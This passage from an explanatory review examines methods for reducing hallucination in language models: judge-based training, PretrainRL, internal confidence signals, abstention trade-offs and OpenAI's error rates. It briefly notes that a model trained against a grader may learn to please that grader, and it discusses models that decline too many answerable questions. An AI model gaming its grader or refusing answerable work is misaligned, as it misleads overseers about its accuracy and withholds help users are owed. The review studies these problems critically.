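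For factuality, the judge is GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. It is given the prefix, the original continuation and a new one, and scores the new one 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. It also rates the quality of each prefix's 16 continuations by comparing them in pairs. The researchers add the two scores and apply DPO, with the highest-scoring continuation as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They also describe a version in which a tuned model rewrites the original text, but they used it only for safety.

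The experiment started from a pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table compares this model with a copy that received more next-token training and a copy trained with the judge.

| Test | Starting model | More next-token training | Training with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| Biographies (FActScore), compared in pairs | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
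| Question answering (HaluEval) | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one true option | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| Average of all factuality tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 36.2% over "standard pretraining" is measured against the starting model. Compared with more next-token training, the gain is about 31%. GPT-OSS-120B graded every test in the table except TruthfulQA, so part of the improvement may come from the trained model learning to produce answers that this grader scores highly. On TruthfulQA, which has fixed answers, the gain was smaller, at about six points. The average on standard tests of general ability rose from 47.6 to 50.5.

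The method requires a lot of computation. The factuality run took 2,000 steps on 64 graphics processors. With 256 prefixes per step, the model wrote about 8.2 million continuations, and comparing every pair once would take about 61 million judgments from a model with 120 billion parameters. Llama 2's original pretraining used about two trillion tokens, and judging even one continuation for every 128 of them would take about 16 billion judgments. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than next-token prediction, but expect it to become worthwhile as computing power grows and new text runs out.

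They also trained a model from scratch, which is the proper test of the claim that tuning comes too late. However, they trained that model for safety and quality and did not measure its factuality. The factuality results therefore show that a judge can improve a base model, but not that it has to be used early in training.

### Training against the model's favourite wrong answers

PretrainRL is also less of a pretraining method than its name suggests, since it continues the training of finished base models. Liu and colleagues aim to lower the probability of popular wrong answers so that the true ones become more likely. They turn facts from a database into questions and collect the model's most probable answers. For each type of question, such as "Who was the composer of…?", they keep the 20 most common answers. They then pair each training question's true answer with five wrong ones from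 this list, one at a time.

The loss adds a weighted next-token loss on the true answer to the DPO loss, because DPO alone can make the wrong answer less probable without making the true one more probable. Iterative RPO, an earlier method, also combines these two kinds of loss. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, whose questions are mostly about little-known subjects.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
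|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Iterative RPO | 32.5% | 41.2% | 33.8% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Including the wrong answers clearly helps, since PretrainRL beat next-token training on the true answers alone by 8 to 10 points on the Qwen models and by far more on Llama. Larger models also learned more, with Qwen3-14B rising from 19.4% to 63.4%. On EntityQuestions, a set of about 175,000 questions, Qwen3-4B improved from 16.4% to 28.2%. The training ran on eight H800 GPUs, far less hardware than the judge method used.

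The paper describes no separate test questions. The models were trained and tested on the same PopQA questions, so the scores mainly measure how well they memorised the answers. Memorisation is useful if a developer has a reliable database of facts to teach, but the scores do not show that the models make fewer false statements about subjects outside the database. Testing for this is especially important because Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts can make it less accurate on others.

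Liu and colleagues checked for damage to other abilities. For Qwen3-4B, the MMLU score hardly changed, GSM8K fell from 83.6 to 81.0, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.1. They describe no noticeable decline, which understates the last drop. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same material did far worse, however, and almost wiped out the model's mathematical ability.

PretrainRL compares base and instruction-tuned models, which helps test whether tuning comes too late. With its method, the base version of Qwen3-4B gained 24.6 points on PopQA, and the instruction-tuned version gained 22.5. The gap was about the same on a second set of questions. Starting before tuning therefore helped a little, but the tuned model's knowledge was not as rigid as the argument requires.

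### Soft targets and predicting representations

Another criticism of the next-token loss is that it gives credit only to the word that follows in the text. After "The student did well in", if the next word is "physics", "maths" gets none. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that this makes models overconfident. They add a second loss, similar to the one in self-distillation but with a larger model as the teacher. Pretraining this way took too much compute, so they tested it in instruction tuning. For each of three models, the share of one-sentence news summaries that an automatic checker found consistent with the article rose by about two points, for example from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama-2-7B. Another measure of hallucination fell slightly for that model, and they did not test factual recall. The criticism is also weaker for common phrases, because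 the corpus contains many continuations of them and the model learns how often each one occurs.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes replacing word prediction with the prediction of an abstract representation of what comes next. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains a predictor $g$ to reduce $\lVert g(s_x)-s_y\rVert^2$, where $s_x$ represents the text so far and $s_y$ represents what follows. The representation can leave out details the model cannot predict. For a stranger's obituary, it might record that a birth date comes next but not which date, so the model would not have to guess.

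The distance is an example of an energy function, which assigns a low number to pairs that fit together and a high number to pairs that don't. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to one over all possible texts, which makes it easier to score a whole answer at once. A system could then search for a low-energy answer instead of committing to each word in turn.

It is difficult to make the energy high for false answers. A model that represents every text by the same numbers has zero loss and treats everything as compatible. Developers can prevent this by showing the model mismatched pairs or by limiting how much text can have low energy. Neither approach separates plausible falsehoods from truths unless the mismatched pairs include such falsehoods or the true statements follow a pattern the model can learn. LeCun's proposal therefore still needs invalid examples or prior knowledge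 that can replace them. A JEPA also has to turn its representation into words to answer a user, and it must then either name a date or abstain.

The closest result to evidence that LeCun's approach reduces hallucination comes from Zhong and colleagues, who compare their loss on internal states to JEPA. Models trained with this loss took fewer illegal steps on maps than those trained with plain multi-token prediction, but the researchers did not test factual accuracy. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) added a similar loss to language models and improved results on tasks such as turning descriptions into database queries, which also provides little evidence about factual errors.

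### Which objectives can escape the bound

The Is-It-Valid bound depends only on the probabilities a finished model assigns, so it applies whatever the training method. Multi-token prediction keeps the next-token loss and discards the extra layers after training, so a sufficiently flexible model would end up with the same distribution as under next-token training alone. Soft targets move the model towards a mixture of the text distribution and the larger model's distribution. If the larger model fits the text well, so does the mixture. An energy-based model fitted to text frequencies would face the same bound.

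A better way of fitting text can still reduce some errors. In *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a short chain of reasoning before it predicts a token in an ordinary document. The reward is how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the true token, compared with a prediction made without reasoning. Across mathematics and science tests, this training raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 30.3% to 36.0%, while more next-token training raised it to 30.9%. Reasoning can help with facts that follow a pattern, such as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, but it can't recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned. The study did not measure hallucination.

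Loss truncation, the "I don't know" token and the judge all move a model away from the text distribution, so they can avoid the bound. The next-token loss trains a model to guess the birthday in a stranger's obituary. Under the judge's factuality score, a continuation with a wrong date scores 0 because it contradicts the original text, while one with no date can score 1. The score therefore favors leaving out details the model can't predict reliably. However, it does not reward detail, and only the quality comparison discourages vague text.

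The judge can penalise the wrong date because it has access to the original document, which the model being trained does not. It can therefore turn ordinary text into examples of what is false, but only for claims the document covers. If the model adds a claim about the person's career that the obituary doesn't mention, the judge has to use what it learned in its own training, which also came from text and has the same gaps and misconceptions. Tan and colleagues instruct the judge to count only clear falsehoods as definite hallucinations, so a plausible invention about an obscure person may get full marks or lose only half a point. A larger judge will have learned more facts than a small model and can pass some of them on. For facts that neither the judge nor the document contains, a developer would have to give the judge another source of evidence, such as the searches that claim-checking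 rewards use after pretraining.

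## Whether a model's own signs of doubt can replace outside checks

A judge that has the original document can mark a date as false without relying on the model that wrote it. A model trained with rewards for abstention, learned self-verification or consistency training has no such document once it is in use, so these methods work only if its internal state differs between facts it recalls and claims it makes up. If that state were the same when the model recalled one person's birthday and when it invented another's, no reward could teach it to abstain only on the second.

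The usual measure of that difference is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, stress that calibration is a different property. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

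### Early evidence of self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, asked it whether its answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as the score. Larger models were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Showing a model several of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped.

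Their other method doesn't need a proposed answer. They added a small output layer and trained it to predict what share of the model's sampled answers to a question would be right. A layer trained only on trivia still partly predicted which mathematics, coding and story-completion tasks the model could do, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. The predicted share also rose when the prompt included a relevant source text.

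Such a layer might only learn which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own correct answers somewhat better than the other's. The advantage was small, so general difficulty may account for much of what the layer learns. An estimate of difficulty is still useful for abstention, but it won't flag a question that most models can answer and this one can't.

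### Where a model decides to answer

More recent work looks for the parts of the network that settle whether a model answers or abstains. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model writes anything, it has a score $z_t$ for every possible first token $t$. They sort the tokens into a set $A$ that begins abstentions, such as "I don't know", and a set $C$ with all the others, and define the margin

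$$\Delta=\max_{t\in C}z_t-\max_{t\in A}z_t.$$

A positive margin means the model favors answering. The margin's sign matched the model's subsequent behavior in 97.6% of cases. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads and its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. To find which parts matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then put pressure on all the gates to open and, in a separate run, to close. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure make up the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all parts. Parts that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining.

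The researchers then strengthened each group by up to a factor of three.

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions the model answered | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger answering parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Stronger abstaining parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |

This is good evidence that the parts influence the decision, but each change reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other by nearly as much. It moves the threshold for answering and does little to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. With much larger factors, the answering parts almost eliminated unnecessary abstention, but the model still answered some unanswerable questions even with the abstaining parts at a factor of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model has information about unanswerability, but that it arrives too late and too weakly to change what the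 model does.

The names of the two groups slightly oversimplify what the parts do, however. Removing the answering parts mostly turned abstentions into answers, the opposite of what their name suggests. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random parts. The answering parts therefore seem to hold much of the information about which questions have answers.

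A small network trained to read the circuit used this information better than the model did. It raised the AUROC to 0.86 and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets it wasn't trained on, it improved accuracy by 6.9 points on average over the margin alone. These results favour training for abstention, because they suggest that models contain useful information they don't use.

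But the questions were unanswerable because, for instance, they asked about the unknown future or the researchers had removed a supporting document. A model can often recognise such a question from its wording or by comparing it with the supplied text. A question about a stranger's birthday, though, has an answer and is worded just like one about a celebrity's. Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to unanswerable questions, so the circuit doesn't show that a model can tell when its answer to an ordinary question is wrong.

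### Training abstention without labels

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested ordinary factual questions. Their score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer, which is $(\log P)/m$ for an answer of $m$ tokens with total probability $P$. They compute it once, before tuning, and use it to choose training targets without needing to know any correct answers. The questions with the lowest scores get "I'm not sure" as their target, and the rest keep the model's own answer, right or wrong.

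The comparison used a recipe like R-Tuning's, in which labels determine when the model should abstain. The training and test sets each had 700 questions and shared no people, places or other entities. Another model judged the answers. The error rates in the table are calculated only over the questions the model answered.

| Model | Errors, untrained | Errors, with labels | Errors, without labels | Coverage, without labels |
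|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods on any model, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 test questions, so its error rate is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way. The researchers also trained each version only once.

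Still, the result makes sense. Labels show the developer where the model was wrong during training, but on a new question even a model trained with labels has to rely on whatever signal of doubt it contains. If that signal is what limits the model, better labels won't help much.

Both methods made the models abstain on most questions. The untrained Qwen3-4B answered 34% of questions correctly when it attempted all of them, while the version trained without labels answered about 7% of questions correctly. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across the six models, so a lot of correct answers fell below the threshold along with the wrong ones.

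### Errors that come with confidence

Asaria and colleagues name confidently wrong answers as their method's main failure. They report that 36% of all items were wrong answers that scored too high for the method to flag. That figure must come from a much more permissive threshold than the one used in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. Training may even reinforce confident errors, because the model's own confident answer becomes the target.

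In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by rewording questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five settings for random sampling. If the model answered any version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it answered every version incorrectly and never expressed doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

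At first, 36% of wrong answers were confabulations. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, mostly because the model now expressed doubt about the others. This supports the idea of an internal signal, but a question stopped counting as a confabulation if the model expressed doubt in just one of dozens of versions, so it could still have stated the falsehood confidently in nearly all of them.

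On average, seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 35.9% of the semantic illusions. The average is a rough guide because results varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. Among the uncertainty signals, those taken from the model's internal activations were the best at finding confabulations, and doubt expressed in the answer was the worst. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they detected, though the other methods corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suspect that much of the added material didn't contain the missing fact.

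### How many right answers a model must withhold

Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and have become little better at telling known facts from unknown ones. In the results they reviewed, the AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One widely used method, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. The model trained with a Brier-score reward scored higher, at about 0.90, but on mathematics.

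To see what such numbers cost, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 750 correctly and 250 incorrectly. Each answer has a score $s$ between 0 and 1. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, the shares of right and wrong answers that score below $s$ are

$$F_{\text{right}}(s)=s^{1.8},\qquad F_{\text{wrong}}(s)=1-(1-s)^{1.3},$$

which gives an AUROC of 0.71. To halve the number of wrong answers, the model must withhold everything below the score at which $F_{\text{wrong}}(s)=1/2$. That score is $1-0.5^{1/1.3}\approx0.413$. The share of right answers below it is $0.413^{1.8}\approx0.204$, so the model withholds 125 wrong answers and about 153 right ones.

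This halves the number of errors but not the error rate among the answers a user sees, since 125 of the remaining 722 answers (17%) are wrong. Halving that rate requires a threshold of about 0.72.

| Goal | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
| Half as many wrong answers | 597 | 125 | 153 (20%) | 17% |
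| Half the error rate among answers given | 335 | 48 | 415 (55%) | 12.5% |

These figures depend on the shapes of the two distributions as well as the AUROC. Shape makes little difference for the first goal, since two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC give 21%. With an AUROC of 0.85, they would give about 7%, so a moderately better signal would save many right answers.

Yona and colleagues report that, in their simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions also discards 52% of the right answers. The total includes questions the model declines, so roughly one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong. On the same curves, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would discard about 97% of the right answers, although this figure depends heavily on the few answers with the highest scores.

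Some researchers conjecture that models may lack the information needed to do much better. As evidence, they note that classifiers trained to read truth from a model's activations often fail on new kinds of statement, and that a model trained to confess deliberate violations didn't learn to report its hallucinations. They acknowledge the opposing view, that the information is there and researchers need better ways to extract it. The network that read the commit-abstain circuit gives that view some support, at least for unanswerable questions.

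### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

If a model can only answer or abstain, abstaining on answers that are each 60% likely to be right withholds, on average, six right answers for every four wrong ones. Yona and colleagues propose that the model give these answers and express its doubt. They call this faithful uncertainty and regard it as part of metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it.

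They measure a model's internal confidence in a claim $a$ by sampling $k$ more answers to the same question and counting contradictions:

$$\text{conf}(a)=1-\frac{\text{number of samples that contradict } a}{k}.$$

The decisiveness of the claim, $\text{dec}(a)$, is the probability that a reader would give it based only on how the model words it. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. Suppose a model writes "She was born on 3 July" and four of ten further samples give another date, so its confidence is 0.6. If the flat statement leads a reader to give the claim a 95% probability, its faithfulness is 0.65. If "I think it was 3 July, but I'm not certain" leads the reader to give it 60%, its faithfulness is 1. On a version of this measure that gives equal weight to every level of confidence, wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5, and current leading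 models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

This goal is easier to reach than truth because a developer can compute the target from the model's own samples. But it rewards a model for reporting how repeatable its answer is, even when the answer is false. If consistency training has taught a model to give the same false date every time, the model would receive the highest score for stating that date without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and leave fixing them to efforts to give models more knowledge.

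Fixed training examples of hedged answers go out of date as the model learns. Wei and colleagues suspected this had happened to their "I don't know" labels in *TruthRL*. A model might also learn a superficial rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers, and reply that a model can hedge only the doubtful date or line of code.

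In one proposal, a model with access to search uses its doubt to decide when to look something up and how far to trust the result, so doubt isn't expected to replace outside checks. Better signals of doubt would make searching more efficient, but a model that is confident in a wrong answer would not search at all.

### Facts that a model has but does not use

Models make some errors even though they can state the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out, and the model has to choose between the two names. Separate questions test whether the model knows the deciding fact about each person.

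| Model | Errors, low / high reasoning effort | Share of errors with both separate questions right, low / high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 55% / 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 58% / 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% / 3.2% | 78% / 80% |

Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the other models' rates. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek greatly, GPT slightly and Gemini not at all. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, errors nearly disappeared.

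Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to habit, where an association common in the training text overrides the fact that should decide the question. In their example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, but many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances. On 500 everyday questions with this kind of trap, four models had error rates between 3.6% and 36.4%.

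The explanation is plausible but unproven. Their theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the model's relative preference between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming that the model follows its habitual associations over the prompt. They also couldn't measure how often the associations occur in the models' training data. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

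These errors are hard to detect from inside the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, detectors that read internal activations had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66 on the scientist questions, and detectors based on uncertainty 0.53 to 0.58. A program that checked the answer against both scientists' profiles reached 0.99, but this is a best case for outside checks because the questions came from those profiles. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model might also catch some of these errors by asking itself the separate questions and comparing the answers, but they didn't test this or let the models abstain.

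### What a fair comparison would require

None of these experiments compares internal signals with realistic outside checks on equal terms. Asaria and colleagues used different entities for training and testing, but drew both sets of questions from the same two collections. Nguyen and colleagues tested their network on new collections, but without an outside check. A stronger test would train a model to abstain using questions on some subjects, such as film and sport, and test it on others, such as chemistry and law.

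A comparison of self-verification with outside checks should require the outside check to find its own evidence. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes that methods based on retrieved evidence are precise when the evidence exists and get worse when the search finds little. Self-verification should also have to beat the model's output probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) makes this the condition for using self-verification. The comparison could also include a compromise from *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), which uses outside checks to label training data and trains a small classifier to detect hallucinations from the model's activations alone.

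All the methods should also leave the model answering the same number of questions. Suppose the model from the worked example has to answer 600 of 1,000 questions on an unfamiliar subject. If it chose at random which 400 to leave unanswered, about 150 of its 600 answers would be wrong. If its internal signal worked as well as in the simulation, about 93 would be wrong, and a search-based check would have to do better than that to be worth using. Researchers should count errors separately for facts that the search can and can't find, and for falsehoods that the model repeats however the question is worded. If the internal signal left close to 150 errors on new subjects, developers would need outside evidence for each subject they wanted the model to handle.

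## What is lost when models make fewer false statements, and how current models score

A model can lower its error rate by getting more of its claims right or by leaving out claims it would probably get wrong. Leaving out claims can go as far as refusing to answer, and Gui and colleagues proved that an objective that counts only falsehoods ends in refusal. Because an error rate alone doesn't show whether a model became more accurate or just left out more claims, methods should be compared when they answer the same number of questions.

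### Saying less and knowing more

Suppose a model writes a biography with 40 claims. Twenty are easy, such as the person's nationality and profession, and 2 of those are false. The other 20 are hard, such as exact dates and the names of minor employers, and 6 of those are false. The model can halve its error rate, from 20% to 10%, by dropping the hard claims, without learning anything.

| Version | Claims | True | False | Error rate |
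|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Hard half dropped | 20 | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Random half dropped | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Better-informed model, nothing dropped | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |

The better-informed model has the same error rate as the one that dropped its hard claims, but it states twice as many true facts. Comparing the models at equal coverage shows the difference in their accuracy. If 3 of the better-informed model's 4 false claims are hard ones, dropping the hard half of its claims leaves 1 error in 20 claims. Its error rate is therefore half the original model's at both full and half length.

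A model needs some skill to choose which half of its claims to drop, because dropping claims at random leaves the error rate unchanged. A crude rule, such as leaving out dates, might be enough. In this example the reader loses 14 true claims and avoids 6 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a true one does good.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists several measures that reflect both the benefits and the drawbacks of abstaining. One is effective reliability, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. If each of the 40 possible claims counts as a question, the original biography scores 0.6, the shortened one 0.4 and the better-informed one 0.8. Another is abstention precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. To calculate it,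 someone must first decide which questions the model should decline.

Published figures are sometimes enough to compare two models at the same abstention rate without a new experiment. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that draws its questions from a database of linked facts, includes two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that were each right about 38.8% of the entities in the questions. Llama was wrong about 30.0% and abstained on about 31%, while Gemma was wrong about 58.7% and abstained on under 3%. If Gemma abstained as often as Llama, it would tie with Llama if it withheld only wrong answers and do worse if it withheld any right ones. Llama is therefore at least as good as Gemma at Llama's abstention rate, however well Gemma can judge its own answers.

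On the same test, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined between 49% and 56% of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* treats as too much abstention. That rate is excessive only if the models could have answered many of the declined questions correctly. Forcing them to answer those questions would show whether they could.

### Four training methods on the same tests

Most of the training results in earlier sections come from different models, questions and graders. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with three others under the same conditions. One tunes the model to abstain, as R-Tuning does. The other two use reinforcement learning with the claim-checking rewards from an earlier section, one with the VeriScore reward and the other with the binary reward.

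Their method is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model usually copies whatever it wrote in its reasoning into the answer, whether or not it had good grounds for it. Luo and colleagues want the model to reason as freely as before but to answer only from the steps it trusts. They make the training examples as follows:

1. The model answers 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
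2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against a web search. A step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold $\tau$, and "unreliable" otherwise.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer. It drops or softens whatever depends on unreliable steps and adds nothing new.

The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer with

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r,\,c,\,\tilde y\mid x)\big],$$

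where $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning, $c$ the labels and $\tilde y$ the rewritten answer. This is the ordinary likelihood loss, so the method is instruction tuning on data that a verifier has shaped. Smaller models go through a second phase, in which a larger model trained in the same way corrects their own outputs token by token.

The threshold $\tau$ acts as a confidence target, like $t$ in Kalai and colleagues' work. Values between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. At 0.4, the penalty for a false claim is only two thirds of the reward for a true one, and a step can count as reliable even when most of its claims lack support. A developer of medical software would want a much higher value.

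The table gives averages over five tests of long answers. Precision is the share of claims that a web search supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 100%. The results for the new method come from the first phase alone.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision / recall | Qwen3-14B: precision / recall | Llama-3.1-8B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 / 79.4 | 62.7 / 79.9 | 62.9 / 67.7 |
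| Abstention | 32.5 / 32.1 | 47.3 / 47.3 | 26.7 / 25.4 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 / 78.0 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.0 / 80.6 |
| Binary reward | 62.7 / 76.2 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 62.6 / 81.0 |
| Reliability labels and rewritten answers | 70.8 / 73.1 | 72.4 / 78.8 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

For Qwen3-14B and Llama, the new method's precision was 7 to 9 points higher than with either reward, and its recall was only about two points lower. Because the recall figures are so close, this is nearly a comparison at equal coverage, and it favours the new method. For Qwen3-8B, recall fell six points from the untuned model, so some of the gain in precision may come from answers that include less. The second phase recovered more than half of the lost recall, with a precision of 69.7 and a recall of 76.8.

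The abstention row looks worse than it should because a refusal apparently scores zero for precision as well as recall, even though it contains no claims and therefore no falsehoods. The row shows that refusing whole questions is a poor way to write long answers, but not that the model made more false statements.

Labelling the reasoning raised the combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). When Luo and colleagues trained on the rewritten answers without the labels, Qwen3-14B scored 69.7 and Llama scored 67.8, about the same as with the two rewards. With the labels, the models scored 73.1 and 71.8.

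### Doubts about that comparison

Recall can hide a large loss of supported claims because an answer gets no credit for exceeding the target, which is the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers. If the target is 15, an answer that shrinks from 30 supported claims to 15 still has a recall of 100%. The new method's answers were 56% to 63% shorter than the untuned models'. Without the cap on recall, Qwen3-8B's answers would need about two and a half times as many supported claims per word for recall to fall so little. Most of what disappeared may have been padding and error, and Luo and colleagues describe the loss of information as minimal. Counting supported claims before and after training would test this.

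The rival methods also did far worse in Luo and colleagues' tests than in their inventors' own. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments, the binary reward lowered the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's answers by about 24 points. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the share fell by 2.5 points, from 39.8% to 37.3%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that versions of the VeriScore reward raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's precision by more than 20 points. In Luo and colleagues' tests, precision rose by only 0.1 points, although recall rose by 13. The questions, graders and starting models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so a team with no stake in any of the methods should repeat the comparison.

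VeriScore also labelled the training data and graded the tests, while GPT-5 rewrote the training answers and acted as the judge within VeriScore during the tests. Training with the VeriScore reward has the same advantage of using the tool that grades the tests, but only the new method trained on answers rewritten by GPT-5.

The tests don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar subjects. The training and test questions come from different collections, so the gains do carry over to new kinds of prompt. But both collections cover general knowledge, and the researchers did not reserve any subject for testing only.

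### OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5

Among commercial models, the clearest case of a lower error rate through abstention is still OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, described in the first section. In that comparison, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini.

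The newer model answers 48% of the questions, getting 22% of the total right and 26% wrong. If o4-mini answered the same share but chose at random which questions to skip, it would get about 12% right and 36% wrong. If it skipped only questions it would have got wrong, it would get 24% right and 24% wrong. The newer model's results are close to the second case, so it isn't merely skipping more questions at random. It may be very good at recognising which answers to withhold, or it may know more than o4-mini and withhold some of what it knows.

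The older model belonged to a generation in which errors had risen. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, which relays a report by The New York Times, OpenAI measured these rates for three models trained to reason:

| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (questions about public figures) | less than half of o3's rate | 33% | 48% |
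| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The newer models, o3 and o4-mini, did worse on both tests. (The 79% figure differs slightly from the 75% that OpenAI published later.) OpenAI said it needed more research to explain the rise, and a spokesperson denied that reasoning models are inherently more prone to hallucination. The low abstention rate of o4-mini suggests one cause. A model that can answer a quarter of the questions correctly and almost never abstains will be wrong about three quarters of the time, and Shi and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers makes models abstain less. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed that such rewards had this effect on o3 or o4-mini.

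Results from the next generation of models support the spokesperson's statement. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested models with web browsing on real ChatGPT prompts and, unusually, counted correct claims as well as errors. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
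| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |
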